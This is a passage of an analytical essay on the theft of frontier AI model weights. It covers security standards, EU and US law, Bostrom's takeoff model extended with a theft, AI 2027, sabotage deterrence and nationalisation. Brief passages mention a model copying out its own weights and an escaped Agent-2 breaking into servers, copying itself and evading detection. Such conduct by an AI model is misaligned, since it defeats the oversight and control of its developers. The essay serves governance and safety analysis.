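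RAND gives an OC4 operation, an ordinary one for an intelligence agency, 100 specialists for a year and a budget of $10 million, or $100,000 per person-year. At that price, an OC3 group's $1 million buys ten person-years of work. If AI agents could do the same work for a tenth of the price, the group could buy 100 person-years, as much as the OC4 operation uses.

AI agents probably help weaker attackers most with ordinary hacking. They can search for software flaws, write convincing messages and read through stolen code, but they don't give a criminal group the advantages of an intelligence agency, such as legal cover, control of a telephone network or a spy inside the company. Methods that depend on people and physical access would stay mostly limited to states.

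Defenders can use the same skills. A developer can use its model to search the company's code for flaws before attackers find them, and it has the advantage of being able to read and fix all of that code. AI could also help where Google's monitoring failed, by investigating every alert and passing the few serious cases to a person.

The frontrunner also has the best model until someone steals it, so it should be able to find flaws that its attackers can't. But it can repair only the systems it controls. Its suppliers may be slow to install a fix, as many organisations were with Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue, and an attacker needs only one way in. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could also target the defender's models by writing code designed to fool an AI system that reviews it. They treat a model that tries to copy out its own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat,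 although their first draft sets no specific measures against it.

AI has probably made it easier to attack an average company, because such companies use a lot of old software and have few people to fix it. It is less clear that AI favours attackers against a leading laboratory, which can spend far more on computing power for defence than most attackers can spend on theft. Laboratories do not have this advantage over the strongest states, which AI also makes more capable.

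### Legal duties to protect weights

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

An earlier draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final version lets each company define its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. Signatories also agree to keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict access to the people and programs that need it, and have outsiders test their security. They must report any theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. Most of these measures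 come from SL2 and SL3, so a company could follow the code and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must also follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

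Neither state sets a minimum level of security. A company could apparently comply with both laws by promising only the measures in SL2 and keeping that promise. Publishing the framework lets customers, journalists and rivals see what the company has promised, which might embarrass a company that promised very little into doing more. The fines are unlikely to push companies to do more, since California's maximum for a violation is about what RAND expects a criminal group to spend on a single attack.

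## Scenarios and models of who holds power after a theft

The law leaves developers largely free to decide how well they guard their weights. The effect of a theft on the balance of power would depend on when in a takeoff it happened and what the thief could do with the copy. Bostrom's simple example of a year-long takeoff can be used to test this with numbers.

### Adding a theft to Bostrom's example

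In the example, the frontrunner starts its takeoff six months before its nearest follower, reaches crossover in month 9 and finishes in month 12. Bostrom argues that the frontrunner could use its lead to disable its competitors permanently (*Superintelligence*, p. 83). The extension below adds a theft to the example and is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose the follower copies the system in month *m*, takes *d* months to put the copy to use, and then improves it at a fraction *s* of the frontrunner's speed. At the time of the theft the frontrunner has 12 − *m* months of work left. The same work takes the thief (12 − *m*)/*s* months, and the thief starts *d* months late, so the final lag in months is

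$$d + (12-m)\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

A follower that works at a third of the frontrunner's speed and steals nothing needs 36 months for the whole takeoff. Since it also starts six months late, it finishes 30 months behind. The table gives the final lag in months if the thief needs one month to get the copy running.

| Theft | Thief as fast as the frontrunner | Half as fast | A third as fast |
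|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Month 3 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Month 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Month 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A slow thief gains most by stealing late, because the frontrunner has by then done most of the work at its higher speed. If the thief works a third as fast as the frontrunner, each month it delays the theft shortens its final lag by two months.

A theft in month 8 might not change the outcome much. The thief would start the copy in month 9, improve it at a third of the frontrunner's speed, and only just reach crossover when the frontrunner finished. The frontrunner would still have nine months to act. A thief who waited until month 11 would have a running copy in month 12 that lacked only the frontrunner's last month of work.

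But the late theft is also the one the frontrunner is most likely to stop. By month 11, the system's value would be obvious to everyone with access to it, and the owner would have had nearly a year to tighten security. The system itself could help guard the building. The thief would also have only a few weeks to act, so a single failure might leave no time for another attempt.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much risk a thief should accept by waiting. For the slowest thief in the table, a theft in month 8 saves 21 months and one in month 11 saves 27. If the thief gets only one attempt and wants to save as many months as possible on average, waiting is better only if the later attempt is at least 78% as likely to succeed as the earlier one. If waiting cut the chance of success from 60% to 40%, the thief would do better to steal in month 8.

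### Which assumptions matter

The results depend heavily on *s*, which nobody knows. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a thief with a fifth of the frontrunner's processors would have an *s* of one-fifth, and a theft in month 8 would leave the thief 17 months behind. If speed rose only with the square root of computing power, the same theft would leave the thief about six months behind. With Bostrom's compact program, *s* would be closer to 1, because hardware would be less of an obstacle. He estimates that a system that started on one personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while a program that already filled a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

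The thief's relative speed might also change during the takeoff. In a comment on her own post, KatjaGrace points out that before crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If the follower kept pace until crossover and then fell to a third of the frontrunner's speed, it would finish 12 months behind without a theft. A theft any time up to month 9 would cut the gap to seven months, and a theft in month 11 would cut it to three. The thief would therefore gain nothing by waiting from month 1 to month 9, and security would get steadily tighter in the meantime.

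The formula also assumes that the frontrunner does not react to the theft. A frontrunner that noticed the theft might cut corners to finish sooner, or attack the thief's data centre.

The gap in ability between two projects can grow even if one stays the same number of months behind the other. Bostrom compares two projects in an accelerating takeoff to cyclists on a steep hill. When the leader passes the top and starts downhill, the distance between them grows, even though the second rider is still the same number of minutes behind.

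### A theft just before the takeoff

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He thinks even a country that had been far behind could then automate its own research and erase the American lead. He didn't think stealing GPT-4 would have helped China much, because GPT-4 couldn't do research.

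His scenario amounts to a small *d* and an *s* close to 1. He says that China could use the stolen weights "immediately", which is possible only if it has a suitable data centre ready. He also suggests that China might build much larger data centres than the United States, partly because it could expand its electricity supply more easily. If so, *s* could be greater than 1, and the advice to a thief would be reversed. A thief that worked one and a half times as fast as the frontrunner would want to steal as early as possible. With a one-month delay, it would finish about ten days before the frontrunner if it stole in month 8, but about three weeks after the frontrunner if it stole in month 11.

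Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of China's prospects. The company argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back, and cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Under the square-root assumption, that would make *s* about 0.3, close to the slowest thief in the table. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened the controls and stopped distillation. The company would profit from both policies, and the forecast depends on Chinese chipmakers making little progress. Still, large data centres need chips as well as electricity, so Aschenbrenner's point about construction is weaker while the controls work.

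In the short term, Aschenbrenner worries even more about the theft of algorithmic insights than the theft of weights. He estimates that stealing these insights could be worth as much to China as having ten or more times the computing power. Stolen weights give the thief a better starting point, while stolen insights raise *s*.

He predicted that, unless security improved, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier. Stolen secrets could explain this, but so could distillation and their own research. He had also expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets, so the short lag is consistent with his warning.

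### A thief without enough processors

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes a theft and its consequences. The leading American developer, OpenBrain, trains a series of models, starting with Agent-1, mainly to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

The scenario uses a "progress multiplier" to measure a model's value to a thief. A multiplier of 1.5 means a developer with the AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. Early versions of Agent-1 have this multiplier, so stealing one could speed up China's algorithmic research by nearly half. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so tripling algorithmic progress alone would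 double the overall pace. A thief with fewer processors could run fewer copies and would gain less.

In mid-2026, China's leaders face the choice described in the extended Bostrom example. Their spies think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. The leaders can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk losing the chance to steal one. They wait, and China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

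The theft helps, but DeepCent does not catch up at once. Its engineers still have to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and only 40% of China's computing power, about 5% of the world's, is in the guarded zone where it builds its main data centre. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy immediately starts to go out of date. By March, OpenBrain has three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies that produce training data, and it has used their discoveries to build Agent-3.

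Russia does worse. Its spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets but fail to get Agent-2, and the secrets are of little use to a country without a large AI project.

In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China also steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind, but OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. The theft adds a strong competitor to a field that already had several, so it would probably change the distribution of power less than a theft from a frontrunner far ahead of everyone else.

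Neither story is evidence that a theft would happen this way, since the writers chose when it succeeds. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts become much less certain after 2026, and that progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The stories are more useful for showing how factors such as security and the supply of processors interact. In *AI 2027* the shortage of processors limits the thief more than OpenBrain's security does, which fits the calculations of what it takes to run and improve a stolen model. It puts OpenBrain's security in mid-2026 at RAND's SL3, close to the rating later reported for real laboratories.

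Anthropic objects to the idea of a race because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest in which a country that puts slightly worse models to use faster might come out ahead. If so, month 12 in Bostrom's example wouldn't decide the outcome by itself, and a thief that finished nine months late could still recover. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the frontrunner uses its lead to stop everyone else.

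### Sabotage instead of theft

A follower that cannot steal the frontrunner's system might try to sabotage it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed making this threat the basis of deterrence between states. If one country came close to a seed AI, its rivals would have reason to fear for their survival, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. They could respond by secretly sabotaging its training runs or, in the extreme, by destroying its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt.

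Pruet and colleagues explain when a weaker country would have reason to attack first. They imagine two nations, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If AI improves gradually, the weaker nation loses more by starting a conflict than by waiting. If AI is about to give the leader an abrupt and decisive advantage, waiting could be worse. One way to write this is that the follower attacks if

$$p \times V > C$$

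where *p* is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, *V* is what the follower would lose if that happened, and *C* is the cost of attacking. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond later.

A successful theft would lower *p*, the probability that the follower ends up dominated if it waits. Suppose the follower would lose 100 units if dominated and 30 if it attacked. If *p* is 50%, it expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it has reason to attack. If a stolen copy reduces *p* to 20%, it expects to lose only 20 by waiting, so it has reason to wait. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that a frontrunner that made its weights impossible to steal might give a frightened rival more reason to bomb the data centre.

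Although theft might prevent a conflict, it can also cause one. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent has cut its data centre off from outside networks.

A stolen copy would make deterrence by sabotage harder to maintain. Before the theft, destroying a few buildings might set the only advanced project back by years. Afterwards, an attacker would also have to find the thief's copies, or destroy enough of the thief's processors to make them useless. A state also can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make important scientific discoveries possible inside a data centre that outsiders can hardly observe. The measures that keep spies away from weights also keep them from learning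 how far a rival has got.

The threat of sabotage deters only actors with a data centre or a country to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine deterrence between states with efforts to keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists. The risk of terrorists getting a model gives governments a reason to protect weights even if they expect their main rivals to get them eventually. Superpowers might even cooperate on this, since neither wants a terrorist group to have the other's model.

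Such cooperation would fail if one developer published a model of the same ability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a hypothetical case in which the Chinese company Z.ai releases an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Terrorists could download it, however well Anthropic protected its own model. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, which would make an open release of a seed AI less likely.

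### Would a theft spread power or hand it to someone worse?

Theft might seem to reduce the danger that one group gains control of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes an objection to Bostrom along these lines before arguing against it. Proponents of the objection, who often cite Christiano, expect technology to spread through theft as well as trade. If they are right, theft helps keep power balanced, and a frontrunner that prevented it would remove one of the checks on its own power.

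The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical test. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

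Soviet espionage probably ended the American nuclear monopoly six months to two years early. It is hard to show that this prevented American domination, because the United States had not tried to dominate the world in the four years it alone had the bomb. Participants in KatjaGrace's reading group also disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a quick attack with the few available bombs might have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory and most of its industry to Germany.

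KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. A bomber force needs thousands of willing people, while a seed AI might need far fewer, so American restraint in 1945 is weak evidence of what a seed AI's owners would do. Bostrom also expects an AI acting for itself to be less restrained than a human government. States rarely risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more, but an AI's goals might make that gamble worthwhile.

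Even a successful theft would distribute power less widely than it might seem. One crude measure of concentration adds up the squares of each holder's share:

$$H = \sum_i x_i^2$$

If concentration of power is measured by adding up the squares of each holder's share, a monopoly scores 1, two equal holders score 0.5, and ten equal holders score 0.1. If the frontrunner and the thief run the same system but the frontrunner has five times as many processors, their shares are five-sixths and one-sixth, and the score is 0.72. The people best able to steal a seed AI work for a few powerful intelligence agencies, so a theft would most likely raise the number of holders from one to two, still leaving most countries and nearly all of the world's people without a seed AI.

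Each state's share of power also doesn't show how power is distributed within it. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could replace those people. A theft by such a government might therefore make power more equal between countries but more concentrated within its own. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* goes further and presents the free world's survival as at stake in the race. Both arguments depend on a democracy being ahead. If an authoritarian state led, the same reasoning would make a theft by a democracy look desirable.

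Aschenbrenner warns that North Korea, Iran and other unpredictable governments could also get the system, along with any new weapons it invents. How much they could do with it would depend on the computing power it required. Pruet and colleagues point out that if important abilities need far larger investments than anyone has yet made, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, but if the barriers are very low, small groups might develop weapons that upset the military balance. A seed AI that filled several data centres would be nearly useless to a small group, though the group might still be able to use a weapon design the AI had already produced, since a design is a small file and takes no special hardware to read.

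A theft could also leave both sides less safe by speeding up the race. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would allow a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. In Bostrom's 2017 example, a developer needs six months to finish a control mechanism. A frontrunner could take those six months and still finish first if its rival was nine months behind, but not if its rival was three months behind. Even the nine-month lead would help only if the frontrunner knew about it.

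Anthropic similarly argues that close competition encourages companies to release models with less testing and governments to avoid regulation. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it has a large lead to protect, but these incentives are plausible whoever is ahead.

If the system is hard to control, it matters less who steals it. The thief gets its flaws along with its abilities, but not the staff who know how it misbehaves, and may lack the monitor that checks its actions. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to break into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection, although it has shown no wish to. A second owner who ran such a system carelessly could let it escape even if OpenBrain never did. A monopoly might therefore be safer than a duopoly if its owner was careful, but outsiders could do little if the owner wasn't.

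### Secrecy and government control

Protecting a seed AI also means deciding who may know about it. In *AI 2027*, the only people who know Agent-2's full abilities are the team that built it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. The secrecy was meant to keep China from finding out, but China learns of the abilities anyway, while the public and most of the American government do not.

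Aschenbrenner thinks only a government project could reduce China's chance of stealing the weights to a single-digit percentage, citing an unnamed security expert for this estimate. Such a project would give a few officials control of an enormously valuable system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run one, warns that existing checks and balances weren't designed for that much power. It calls for controls similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

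The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because the US chain of command leads to one person, the president. It ensures that nobody launches a weapon without authority, but does much less to restrain the president. Someone would also have to make many daily decisions about what a seed AI works on, most of them less visible than a missile launch.

Security doesn't require keeping everything secret, however. An egress limit stops weights from leaving the building, but it doesn't prevent legislators from learning what the system can do or what its owners are using it for. Bostrom's 2017 paper favours this kind of partial openness, in which outsiders can examine a project's plans and help with its safety work. Guards and auditors would still have to trust each other, and a description of the system's abilities could help a rival. But protecting the weights wouldn't require hiding the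 project's purpose from elected representatives.

Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff (*Superintelligence*, p. 84). Nationalisation would shift power more completely than any theft, because the government would get the computers and staff along with the software, and the company would lose them. In the terms of the extended example, *d* would be close to 0 and *s* close to 1, unless the researchers left.

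Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from those who decide how to use it. Scientists and engineers at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb, but the military directed them and the president directed the military. The American electorate, about a tenth of the world's adults at the time, could vote the president out. Nationalising a seed AI could therefore make it answerable to more people than leaving it under a company's board would, if elections and courts continued to work. In a dictatorship, nationalisation would make it answerable to fewer people.

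A government would first have to recognise the breakthrough. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard for one, and that they might miss it because they were too rigid or because the subject had become associated with cranks. This is less likely now that governments discuss AI as a matter of national security, though an agency might still misjudge how close a particular laboratory was to a breakthrough.

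If a foreign state steals an AI system, the developer's own government could respond by taking more control of the original. In *AI 2027*, the president's advisers argue before the theft against nationalising the developer, OpenBrain, saying that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After the theft, the White House adds soldiers and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The company keeps its ownership but loses some of its independence.

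### The trouble with a joint project

Countries could try to avoid both theft and monopoly by building a seed AI together. Bostrom thinks a well-funded international project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if monitoring forced its rivals to stay small and secret. But he writes on page 86 that a country might not join if it thought it could succeed alone, or if it feared that its partners might take the project's insights for a secret national project.

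The extended example also applies to such a partner. Suppose it leaves in month 8 with a copy, needs a month to start it, and works a third as fast as the joint project. It would then finish nine months after the joint project. The more processors a country has kept at home, the higher its *s* and the more it gains by leaving. A joint project would therefore be more stable if its members committed most of their computing power to shared data centres, but whichever country hosted those data centres could seize them.

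Strict security would only partly solve the problem. *Superintelligence 28*, a later post for KatjaGrace's reading group, reports Bostrom's view (p. 253) that an international project might deserve nearly infeasible security, including almost complete isolation from the world. Isolation could stop outsiders from reaching the weights, but a partner's scientists would be entitled to learn the project's insights and could take them home.

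Bostrom's examples of earlier cooperation between countries aren't very encouraging. Countries worked together on the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider mainly to split the cost, and neither project offered them a decisive military advantage. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the United States wouldn't even share its milking technology. During the Second World War the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid the project from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally.

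Sources also disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic thinks a large lead would give the United States its best chance of engaging China productively on safety. *Superintelligence 28* summarises Bostrom as arguing that countries should begin early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, even though few of them yet see why the project matters. A large lead gives the leader bargaining power but less reason to share, and it gives the follower more reason to suspect a trick. The possibility of theft somewhat strengthens Bostrom's case, because a frontrunner that expected to lose its monopoly to spies anyway would give up less by agreeing to share control while it still had something to trade.
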